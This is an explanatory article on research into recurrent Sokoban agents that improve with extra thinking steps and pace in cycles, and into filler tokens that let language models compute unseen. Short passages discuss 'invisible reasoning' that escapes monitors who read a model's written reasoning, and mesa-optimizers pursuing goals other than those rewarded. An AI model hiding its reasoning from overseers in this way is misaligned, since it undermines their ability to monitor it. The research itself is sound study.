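# Extra thinking steps in recurrent Sokoban agents and filler tokens in language models

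## What are thinking steps, pacing and filler tokens?

Thinking steps, pacing and filler tokens give a neural network more computation before it commits to an output, though they look useless to an observer. The terms come from two separate lines of research. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They noticed that it sometimes paces near the start of a level, walking in a circle back to where it began without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave large language models questions such as sums of atomic numbers, with a row of dots (the filler tokens) between the question and the place for the answer. The models got more questions right with the dots than without them, even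 though the dots were the same for every question and so carried no information about any of them.

When a Sokoban agent moves in a circle or a language model outputs a row of dots, that behavior may be the only outward sign that the network is still computing, even though it looks like waste.

### Sokoban and its rewards

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban in 1981; the name is Japanese for "warehouse keeper". The player sees a warehouse from above as a grid of squares and has to push every box onto a storage square, which AI researchers call a target. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can never pull a box.

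The ban on pulling makes the game hard. To push a box to the left, the player must stand on its right. A box against the right-hand wall can therefore slide along the wall but never come away from it, and a box in a corner can never move again. If its target lies elsewhere, the level can no longer be solved. Racanière, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose Sokoban as a test because many moves are irreversible, so a player has to plan before moving. They used generated levels, so an agent could not rely on memorizing them. Taufeeque and colleagues also used generated levels, 900,000 of them for training, each with four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid whose outer ring is wall.

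An agent, in this field, is a program that chooses actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the program so that the total reward goes up. In the version of Taufeeque and colleagues the agent gets:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| each step | −0.1 |
| a box placed on a target | +1 |
| a box removed from a target | −1 |
| all boxes on targets | +10 |

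The step cost varies between papers. Guez, Mirza and colleagues, who designed this type of agent, give it as −0.01 in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), as do Bush, Chung and colleagues in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

A typical training level takes 30 steps to solve. An agent that does this earns 4 points for the boxes and 10 for finishing, and loses 3 for its steps, for a total of 11. If it instead jams the last box and wanders until the limit of 120 steps, it earns 3 points for the other boxes and loses 12, for a total of −9. The difference is 20 points, and a circle of four moves takes away 0.4, so circling is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a jam by at least two percentage points. This calculation ignores discounting, the usual practice of counting later rewards for less. With a step penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.1, about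 a third of a percentage point would be enough. These rewards could make circling worthwhile, but the calculation doesn't show that the agent circles for that reason.

### Recurrent networks, thinking steps and cycles

The Sokoban agent runs on a recurrent network. Such a network keeps a state, which is a long list of numbers, and carries it from one time step to the next. At each step it combines the old state with what it sees now:

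s(t) = g(s(t−1), i(t))

Here i(t) is the encoding of the current picture of the level, s(t) is the new state, and g stands for the network's layers. The agent's network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which runs its layers several times within each game step. It then picks its action from the new state. Because the old state is also an input, the network gives different results when it is shown the same picture twice, and it can continue work it left unfinished at the previous step.

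In a thinking step, the experimenter shows the agent the same observation again and discards the action it picks, so the game stands still and only the agent's internal state changes. Guez and colleagues tried up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level, replacing the agent's chosen action with a "no-op" (NOOP), which does nothing in the game but lets a time step pass.

In some versions of the game, such as the one used by Bush and colleagues, the agent can choose a NOOP, which means not moving. The original agent of Taufeeque and colleagues had only the four moves, so it could not wait in place, but it could walk in a cycle, a run of moves that starts and ends in the same game state. Pacing is the habit of walking in such cycles while the agent's plan is unfinished. The "plan" is the sequence of future moves that a researcher can read from the network's state.

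Thinking steps and cycles both give the network time to compute. The experimenter imposes a thinking step, whereas the agent creates a cycle through its own moves and is penalized for each one. The picture also changes a little during a cycle because the agent's figure moves.

### Transformers and chain of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The models in the filler-token experiments are transformers, which have no recurrent state. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers, about 60 in the two models that Brauer and colleagues examined most closely, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. For every token position, the network starts with a vector of about 7,000 numbers and passes it through the layers in order. Each layer computes a correction δ and adds it to the incoming vector h, giving h′ = h + δ. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because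 layers add to it rather than overwrite it, a result from an early layer can stay available to later ones.

Attention also moves information between positions. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The better a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more of the earlier position's value is added to the later position's residual stream. Because information never flows from later positions to earlier ones, the model can compute each key and value once and store them in the KV cache. Apart from the text itself, this cache is the only way earlier computation can affect later tokens.

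In this design, the amount of computation depends on the length of the text. To produce the next token after K tokens, the model computes only K vectors in each layer, so a hard question in ten words gets less computation than an easy one in fifty. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, called this limit arbitrary and looked for a way to avoid it.

The familiar way around it is chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Asked for silicon's atomic number plus 62, a model might write that silicon is number 14 and that 14 plus 62 is 76. Each written token adds a position and goes back in at the bottom of the stack as input, so the model can build on its own intermediate results. A human can also follow the written reasoning.

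### Filler, pause and padding tokens

Filler tokens keep the additional positions and drop the content. They are tokens that carry no information about the question and stand between it and the answer. A question from the experiments of Brauer and colleagues looks like this in the two conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Without filler | Question: What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62? Answer: |
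| With ten dots | Question: What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62? Filler: . . . . . . . . . . Answer: |

Instructions before the question tell the model to reply immediately with only a number, so it has no chance to write "14" anywhere. Five solved examples show it the format, and in the filler condition these also contain dots. In one example from Brauer and colleagues, the model had to add two facts whose values are 77 and 35. It failed without filler and gave 112 with filler. The uplift is the gain in accuracy over the same prompt without filler.

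Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, compare immediate answers with answers given after filler and after a chain of thought, and later work uses the same comparison. The simplest filler is a row of dots, but Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, animal names and US states. They count a sequence as filler if the same one follows every question, so its content can't help with a specific problem such as multiplying two particular numbers. They call computation "invisible reasoning" if it affects the output but leaves nothing in the text that a reader could interpret.

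Pause tokens, which are closely related to filler tokens, are blank tokens that a model learns to use for extra computation before it answers. Goyal and colleagues added one new token to the vocabulary, placed copies of it after the question, and ignored the model's output until it had processed the last copy. The new token added 1,024 adjustable numbers to a model with a billion, so it could hardly store any knowledge of its own. Goyal and colleagues trained models with the pauses in place, whereas a filler experiment can use ordinary dots and a model that was never trained to use them as filler.

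Padding tokens are studied in complexity theory, the study of which problems a given kind of machine can solve with given resources. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, append blanks to an input, using a symbol the input never contains, and ask what a transformer can then compute. They treat padding as a chain of thought in which every token has to be blank. This restriction lets the network process all the blanks at once, because they are there from the start, whereas it must write an ordinary chain of thought one token at a time. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) treats padding as an abstract version of pause symbols.

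Filler tokens are only loosely comparable to the Sokoban agent's thinking steps. A thinking step passes the network's state through the same layers again, while a filler token adds a position to the sequence without adding layers.

### Reading a fact and showing that the network uses it

A researcher with access to a network can record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, but it is hard to know what they mean. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some fact from activations. One probe from Taufeeque and colleagues takes the 192 numbers that the Sokoban network holds for a square of the grid and predicts which direction the agent will next walk from that square, or that the agent will not visit it again. If the probe's predictions are accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about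 the agent's route.

A probe's success does not mean the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, a network might keep count of the steps so far. Late in a level, more boxes tend to stand on targets, so a probe could estimate the number of placed boxes fairly accurately from the step count, even if the agent's decisions don't depend on how many boxes are placed. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might work out the answer itself from traces of the raw picture of the level in the activations.

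To show use, one has to intervene: change the activations, and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. For a linear probe with weights p, the score for a direction such as "up" is the product h·p, where h now stands for the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change to h that brings this score up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

If the score is already above α, the researchers leave it unchanged. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero, let the agent continue, and check whether it moves up. Even when a probe can read the agent's route, altering what it reads may rarely change where the agent goes. The route probe scored 72.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, but on average the agent followed the altered direction in only 7.1% of cases.

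A successful intervention is good evidence that the network uses the edited information, but a failed one may only mean that the edit was too small or in the wrong place. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, edited only the square where the agent or the box stood at that moment. The activations for the other squares still held the old route, which gave the network contradictory information. The researchers suspect that this interfered with some of their tests.

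The logit lens is a readout for language models that needs no training. A transformer converts the vector from its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If "14" ranked first at one of the dots after the silicon question, the model would probably have retrieved silicon's atomic number by then. The logit lens doesn't show whether the model uses that information. To test this, Brauer and colleagues ran a model on two questions and replaced the second run's KV-cache entries for the dots with the corresponding entries from the first. If the second run's output then shifts towards the first question's answer, the content at the dots affects the output.

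Better accuracy alone is weaker evidence than either. Baherwani and colleagues point out that extra tokens also shift positions and redistribute attention, and may act as a cue about how to respond. In one of their settings, accuracy still improved when they blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, so the improvement there did not come from work on the question at those positions.

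For both the circling agent and the row of dots, we need to find out whether the system uses seemingly empty time or tokens to compute something, and how an outsider could know. Pfau and colleagues saw a practical problem here for language models, because the most common methods for making them safe judge the text they produce. The problem is one of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from the available evidence, such as its written reasoning. A row of dots contains no written reasoning, so the overseer has only the answers and the activations.

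## How do extra thinking steps help a Sokoban agent?

Extra thinking steps help a Sokoban agent because they let its network work out more of a plan before the first push. Normally the network has to produce a move at every time step, even if its plan is incomplete, and one premature push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers first saw the benefit in 2019, in the agent's results. They have since learned to read the plan from the network's activations and have traced much of the planning process to particular weights.

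### The original experiment

Guez and colleagues asked whether a network can learn to plan without having planning built in. Programs that plan usually contain a model of the game, which predicts the result of each move, and a procedure such as tree search, which uses the model to try out moves before making any. A model-free agent has neither, and learns how to choose moves from reward alone. After a billion game steps of training, Guez and colleagues' model-free agent solved 99% of unseen Sokoban levels. I2A, an agent with a learned model of the game, solved 84% when they retrained it in their own setup. Its designers had reported 90% in a somewhat different setup.

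A high score doesn't prove that an agent plans. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour and did not look inside the network. They argued that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think. Their agent generalized well. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version of the network. When they gave it seven boxes instead of the four it had trained with, its performance dropped by just 3.5%.

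Guez and colleagues gave five trained networks up to ten extra thinking steps at the start of each level. On 5,000 levels of medium difficulty, success rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM, a standard recurrent network whose state isn't laid out like the board, did not improve. Thinking steps bring no new information, so any improvement must come from repeating the same computation. A search algorithm also improves when it runs for longer. They concluded that the network had learned a strategy that it refines by repeating identical steps, which they considered an essential property of a planning algorithm.

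The measured benefit of extra thinking steps may depend on the choice of levels. Guez and colleagues built the medium set only from levels that a weaker network failed to solve in ten attempts. They had wiped that network's memory at every time step, so the set may favour levels where carrying computation over from one step to the next helps. On the easier "unfiltered" levels, taken straight from the level generator, an agent that already solves 99% has little room to improve.

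A delay could also help without any planning. A recurrent network normally starts a level with an empty state, and a few idle steps might just bring that state into the range where the network works well. Researchers can't tell this warm-up from planning by success rates, so later researchers had to look at the network's state.

### Inside the DRC(3,3)

The best all-round network in the 2019 experiments was the DRC(3,3). It consists of ConvLSTM layers, which combine an LSTM with convolution. An LSTM uses gates to control how much of its old state it keeps and how much new information it writes. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of a grid, so the state of a ConvLSTM has the same shape as the warehouse, with separate numbers for each square. Each filter covers only a square and its eight neighbours.

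One update of a layer looks like this:

c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here c is the layer's internal memory, h is its output (the hidden state), and ⊙ means multiplying arrays entry by entry. The layer computes the gates f, i, j and o from the encoded picture, the output of the layer below and its own previous output.

The DRC(3,3) stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times, called ticks, in every game step, so it does nine layers of computation before each move. The output of the third layer goes back into the first at the next tick. Information would spread slowly if it could only pass between neighbouring squares, so the network also has a shortcut called pool-and-inject, which takes the average and maximum of its activations over the whole board and feeds a combination of them to every square. After the third tick, a small conventional network turns the result into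 a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt this agent and trained it for two billion game steps on unfiltered levels. Their network has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues reported about two million for the same design, but privately confirmed that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the published numbers were wrong. The rebuilt agent solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones. Like the original, it learned only from rewards, without being given a planning algorithm or examples of plans.

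### How large the gain is, and which levels benefit

In the replication, six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. If the 4.7% means percentage points, as seems likely, the thinking steps reduced the agent's failures by about a fifth.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), reports the same 4.7% gain but attributes it to showing the network the first picture ten times. Ten is the most that Guez and colleagues tried, and they give the gain only as "about 5%". Most plausibly, the 4.7% comes from the six steps of the replication, and the later paper combined it with the ten steps of the original. The mix-up matters little, because both experiments used medium levels and found nearly the same gain.

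Extra thinking steps help more on harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the fewest thinking steps the agent needed to solve them, and found that levels requiring more thinking steps also had longer optimal solutions. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

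An agent that hurries to place a box and so fails to finish the level earns less reward, even after the 3% per-step discount used in training. The bonus of 10 for finishing is still worth about 4 when it is 30 steps away, while placing a box now earns only 1.

In one example, three boxes matter, A, B and C. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right, then blocks B's way while trying to push A to its target, and can no longer solve the level. With six thinking steps, it pushes A first, which leaves room for B and then C. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an account for general readers from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a level that the agent can solve either way but solves by a more direct route after thinking. On one level, however, the agent with thinking steps starts with a different box, has to walk back for the others, and finishes later than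 it would have without them.

Even without forced thinking, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that thinking steps do more than postpone one bad push. The network seems to use them to form a more complete solution, which changes the agent's actions.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of it was present after 70 million game steps, less than 4% of the full training. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also reports that the effect fades only on comparatively easy levels. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network gets better at judging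 when a medium level needs more thought, so forced steps help less. The cycles that the agent makes unprompted would be one way to get that extra thinking time.

### A plan that grows tick by tick

The replication team's most useful probe, the box-direction probe, works like their probe for the agent's route, but predicts the next push of a box from each square instead of the agent's next step. It reaches an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 and gets more than 90% of box moves right 50 steps before they happen. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the sequence of box moves as the agent's plan, since it contains most of the information needed to solve a level.

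The network also uses this information. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe indicated a different direction, the box went in the new direction in 49.3% of cases on average. Many of the failures make sense because the new direction would have wedged the box against a wall. The researchers therefore added a best-case measure, in which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The success rate on this measure was 82.5%. It is more generous because it allows three attempts instead of one, but it also leaves out instructions that a competent player should ignore.

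Bush and colleagues independently found a similar result in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers then added a vector meaning "never" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the choice was about its own walking route, depending on the layer they edited, and in 56% to 81% when the choice was about a box's route. With random vectors of similar size, the rate was at most 34%.

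Edits to the walking route worked in the handcrafted levels but almost never in the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues. Much of this difference comes from the levels. While the agent is pushing a box, the box's route determines where the agent walks, so changing the walking route alone has little effect. In the handcrafted levels, the agent could choose freely between two paths before it reached any box. The replication used ordinary hard levels, where such choices make up only part of the play.

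Bush and colleagues used probes to read the agent's plan during thinking steps. They held the agent still for five steps (15 ticks) and applied the probes after every tick in 1,000 episodes. The plan predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same improvement in their network. They also measured the plan's length by adding up the unbroken chains of planned pushes that start at the boxes, and found that these chains grew considerably during the thinking steps.

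The F1 score compares the plan with the agent's later actions, not with a correct solution, so a network that stuck to a bad plan would also score well. But the agent solves more levels after thinking, so at least some of its plans must be improving and not just becoming more fixed. The findings are also evidence against the idea that the extra steps only warm up the state, since a warm-up alone gives no reason to expect longer chains of pushes.

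Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network after every million game steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps than with none. The two measures correlated strongly, and the agent reliably gained from extra time only once the plan was well formed. This correlation can't establish what causes the gain, because many abilities improve together during training, but it fits with the results of the interventions.

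### How the network builds its plan

The probes show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the same trained network and found that they hardly needed probes. The hidden states of its three layers contain 96 channels, each a map with one number per square, and a person can recognise what most of these maps mean.

| Group of channels | Number | What strong activation on a square stands for |
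|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a future push of a box from this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | a future step of the agent from this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | future movement in any of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the move that the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
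| Unlabelled | 21 | nothing that the researchers could identify |

The path channels are the 59 channels for box movement, agent movement and combined paths. One test of their importance erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous time step and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't explained by there being more of them. The network therefore stores its long-range plans mainly in the path channels.

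Writing directly into the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than editing through the 2024 probe. The improvement was larger for agent movement, where the rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network builds its plan from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Filters applied to the picture activate a few squares next to each box and target. The squares next to a box are the beginning of a possible route, and those next to a target are the end of one.

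Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution uses to combine a square with its neighbours. If a square is active in a channel for pushes to the right, a forward kernel activates the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, where the box would have come from. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Other kernels make turns by passing activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a route tends to turn only where it can't continue straight.

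These kernels encode part of the game's rules: where a box ends up after a push. The network learned this in training without being given a model of the game. Other weights contribute negative values at walls and at the end points of a route, which stops the route from running through a wall or past its target.

The negative values also let the network abandon a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate this on a 20-by-20 level in which a route grows backward from the target and reaches a junction. It continues straight up, because the straight kernels are stronger, then turns right and runs into a wall. The wall produces negative activation, which the extension kernels carry back along the route towards the junction. The route weakens, the alternative direction at the junction becomes active, and the new branch connects with the fragment coming from the box. When the researchers forced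 the values at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack, and its final plan went through the wall.

Sometimes a box has two workable routes. The channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so a small advantage for one soon grows until the other disappears. One level had two equally good routes, either down and then right, or right and then down. Both were active at first, but the network settled on one within a few ticks. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

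This competition could cause problems when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this by storing the later push in separate long-term channels, which do not take part in the competition. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the later one moves into a short-term channel.

The network turns its plan into a move by copying the box routes into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box. Similar kernels connect the agent to the box. The next-action channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square, and the researchers could change the agent's move in 99.7% of cases by editing the last set of these channels. After each move, the new picture cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

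This mechanism explains much of the behaviour described above. A route grows by only a few squares per tick, so the two ends of a long route take more ticks to meet than those of a short one. If the agent has to act before they meet, it acts on an incomplete route. Six thinking steps add 18 ticks in which the plan can grow while the boxes stay in place. That would explain why levels with long solutions gain the most, although the researchers did not test this connection level by level.

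The account is incomplete because 21 channels remain unlabelled, and most of the detailed analysis covers a single trained network. But the researchers also found extension kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

### Is the network searching?

Researchers agree that the network has a plan and uses it, but they have disagreed about whether it finds the plan by search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined a search algorithm as one that generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC(3,3) does not do this.

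One reason was that the researchers found no values for individual plans. If the network compared plans by their value, one might expect to find different values along competing routes, but probes on single squares showed no such pattern. A probe that reads the whole board can recover the network's estimate of the reward still to come almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that this probe just counts the squares the agent still has to cross, a number that nearly determines the remaining reward.

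Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network with A*, a classic search algorithm that examines positions one at a time, starting with those that look closest to a solution. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines more positions, but they found no such correlation. This is weak evidence against search in general. The number of positions A* examines depends on its heuristic, the way it estimates the remaining distance, which here was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. The DRC also works on all parts of the board at once. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the network may search with a different heuristic.

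Bush and colleagues argued that the network searches, based on watching its plans form. In one of their levels, the shortest route for a box leads down through a corridor, but the box would then block the corridor and the agent could not get behind it to finish. The network first plans this route, then changes a few ticks later to a longer one that works. In other levels the plan switches a box to a different target, or several routes grow at once. The network also forms plans on boards without the agent, and it revises its plans when walls appear or disappear during the game. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a bidirectional search that runs in parallel. This evidence is suggestive, but they judged it by eye, mostly on levels designed to make the plans easy to see. When a plan changes, it is also unclear whether the network evaluated the old plan or simply overwrote it with the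 new one.

In 2024, the replication team did not find two plans present at the same time or a mechanism for choosing between them. In 2025, they found both through path-channel analysis, at least for fragments of routes. Two candidates can be active together, obstacles weaken the bad ones, and the strongest suppresses the rest. In the slides for a talk on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they can identify the plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function".

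Each step in the game reduces the reward, so a proper value should fall as a route gets longer. The activations in the path channels don't do this. The network picks short routes only because their ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. When routes tie, the choice depends on the weights with which directions inhibit each other, which are unequal by an accident of training.

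The evidence so far indicates that the network performs a kind of search, extending and pruning pieces of routes in parallel. This satisfies a loose reading of the 2024 definition, which allows partial plans. No one has shown that the network generates complete alternative solutions and compares their rewards, so someone who insists on that part of the definition can still deny that the network meets it.

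The answer matters to the researchers for more than terminology. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Such a system might pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In this network, the difference is that the path channels leave out the penalty for each step, which is harmless.

### Smaller networks, a network without memory, and larger levels

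The effect doesn't require three ticks per step. The DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per step, also solves more levels with thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues could read a plan from it too, with an F1 score of 72.3, though mainly for the near future. Its plans also improve with time, but the extra steps don't help it solve levels that need increasingly long solutions, whereas they do help the DRC(3,3) in this way.

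The ResNet in the same paper is a useful control because it is a feedforward network with no memory. It has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC(3,3). A probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5, so it also forms a plan. The plan develops from layer to layer within a single pass and does not improve during the game. Thinking steps can't help the ResNet, because the same picture always leads to the same result. It solved 59.4% of the medium levels, against 76.6% for the DRC(3,3).

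The results for the ResNet and the plain LSTM from 2019 suggest that a network needs both a grid layout and a memory to benefit from extra thinking steps. The LSTM had a memory, but it wasn't laid out like the board, and the network didn't improve with extra steps. The ResNet processes the picture as a grid but has no memory for storing unfinished work. The DRC has both. However, the networks also differ in size and skill, which could affect the results, and a weak player like the LSTM may have had no useful plan to extend.

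The DRC trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its last part accepts no other size. To try larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with simple probes that read the next move from the final layer. They ran the modified agent on levels from a public collection by Borgar Þorsteinsson, some with many more boxes and several times the area. They tested it with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 thinking steps.

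In most sets of levels, two to four extra steps helped somewhat and further steps added nothing. In a set of small levels made for children, success rose from 86.9% to 93.4% with two steps. These gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers report the best result across all step counts for each set, and some of the variation will be luck. The agent solved no levels in the hardest sets with any number of extra steps.

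The best number of thinking steps varies widely between levels. The agent needs 128 steps to solve one large level, by far the longest useful delay in these experiments. It solves another with anywhere from 0 to 16 steps but fails with 32 or more. Extra time can evidently make a plan worse, so no single number of steps suits every level.

The limit is clearest in levels the researchers designed as a stress test. The agent has to push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a zig-zag of vertical lanes. There is little to decide, but the route is very long. The agent solves these levels up to 15 by 15, but from 16 by 16 upwards it fails no matter how many thinking steps it gets. It pushes the boxes through some of the lanes but doesn't find the rest of the way.

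The later analysis of the weights suggests that the network failed on large zig-zag levels because its weights, tuned on small boards, were too weak to keep such long plans stable. More time spent repeating the same computation could not make up for that. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of the plan-extension kernels by 1.2, the same network could keep longer routes stable and solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level.

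## Does the Sokoban agent pace in order to think?

The agent does pace in order to think, in a limited sense. When it starts a cycle early in a level, its plan is usually still poor. The plan improves while the agent walks, and most of these cycles don't happen if the agent gets thinking steps instead. But some cycles are mistakes, and there is little evidence that the network represents that it is pacing, let alone a reason for it.

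The habit is odd because each step reduces the agent's reward, which should discourage moves that lead nowhere. Taufeeque and colleagues still counted 13,702 cycles across the 50,000 medium-difficulty validation levels, or about one for every four levels. The agent can't be pacing to gather information, since it sees the whole board from the start.

### What a cycle costs

Without discounting, a four-move cycle is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a jam by about two percentage points. The 3% discount per step used in training raises that threshold considerably.

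Here is a simplified calculation. It ignores the rewards for individual boxes and assumes that the agent either solves the level in T steps or keeps walking until the limit of 120. Solving the level then returns

R(T) = −0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97^(T−1)) + 10 × 0.97^T ≈ −3.33 + 13.33 × 0.97^T

| Outcome | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| solved in 30 steps | 2.01 |
| solved in 34 steps, after a four-step cycle | 1.40 |
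| not solved within 120 steps | −3.25 |

If the agent would have solved the level anyway, it loses 0.61 points by cycling. About 0.38 of this is the step penalty, and the rest comes from receiving all other rewards four steps later.

Suppose the agent solves the level with probability p if it sets off at once, and with probability q if it walks the cycle first. Success is worth 5.26 points more than failure if the agent sets off at once, and 4.65 points more if it walks the cycle. The cycle raises the expected return only if 4.65 × q is greater than 5.26 × p, so q must be more than about 1.13 times p. An agent with a 70% chance of success would have to reach 79%, a gain of nine percentage points instead of two. Counting the box rewards would increase the required gain somewhat, because the cycle delays those too.

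The factor of 1.13 hardly depends on how long the level is. A four-step cycle therefore can't be worthwhile on a level that the agent already solves more than 88% of the time, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The fully trained agent solves nearly all ordinary levels. Even on medium levels, pacing every time would do more harm than good. Six free thinking steps multiplied the agent's success rate there by only about 1.06, and it would need a factor of about 1.20 to make up for walking those steps.

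So pacing makes sense as a way to earn reward only if the agent paces mainly where it would otherwise probably fail, or if the extra time also shortens the rest of the route. Some evidence suggests that extra time does shorten routes. On 19.0% of medium levels, the agent succeeded both with and without the six thinking steps and earned more with them, while on 5.3% it succeeded both times and earned less with them.

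Hanna and Corrado (2025) analysed this trade-off in general terms in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*. In their model, an agent can take "thought actions", which change its internal thought state τ but leave the world state s unchanged and earn no reward. A thought that would change τ to τ′ is worth γ × v(s, τ′), where γ is the discount factor and v is the total reward the agent can expect. They prove that a step of training replaces an ordinary action with a thought only if v(s, τ′) is greater than v(s, τ), so the agent must act better after the thought than it would have before.

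They also prove that the best possible agent never takes a thought action, because it could immediately do whatever it would do after thinking and collect the reward sooner. In one of their examples, an agent has to walk along a row of ten squares to a goal. It starts with a bad habit in one thought state and a good habit in the other. In training, it first learns to switch to the good habit before walking, but after ten rounds it walks directly to the goal without switching.

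The agent has to move at every step, so a cycle is the closest it can get to a thought action. If the theory carries over, pacing is a workaround for limited computation. A perfect player could choose its first move immediately, but the DRC(3,3) has nine layers of computation to find that move, which may not be enough on a hard level.

### Time to think, or a mistake?

The cycles might give the network time to finish its plan, and training might have kept them for that reason. They might instead be errors that training never quite removed. This second explanation is plausible because a cycle on an easy level does little harm, and because the training procedure included a small term that favours varied choices of moves, which works against removing every wasted step.

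Some detours do look like errors. Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level with one box next to its target and two equally good paths. The agent took three steps along the right-hand path. Meanwhile, the route a probe read from its activations grew towards the box. Once the route was connected, the agent turned round, returned to the start and took the left-hand path. When the researchers edited the activations on the first step to favour either path, the agent followed that path without the detour.

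In this level the agent acted on an unfinished plan, and then the plan changed. The detour gave the network several more steps of computation, but it didn't need them to choose between two equally good paths. This makes the error explanation harder to dismiss, because such detours also tend to happen early, while the plan is unfinished, and extra thinking time would probably prevent them too.

### Cycles start early, when the plan is poor

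Most of the cycles start within the first five steps of a level, when the network's memory is nearly empty and a delay can still prevent a bad first push. If the agent were slipping at random, its cycles would be spread over the whole level, so the timing counts against random slips. But the timing fits the half-finished plan in the toy level just as well as it fits pacing to gain time to think.

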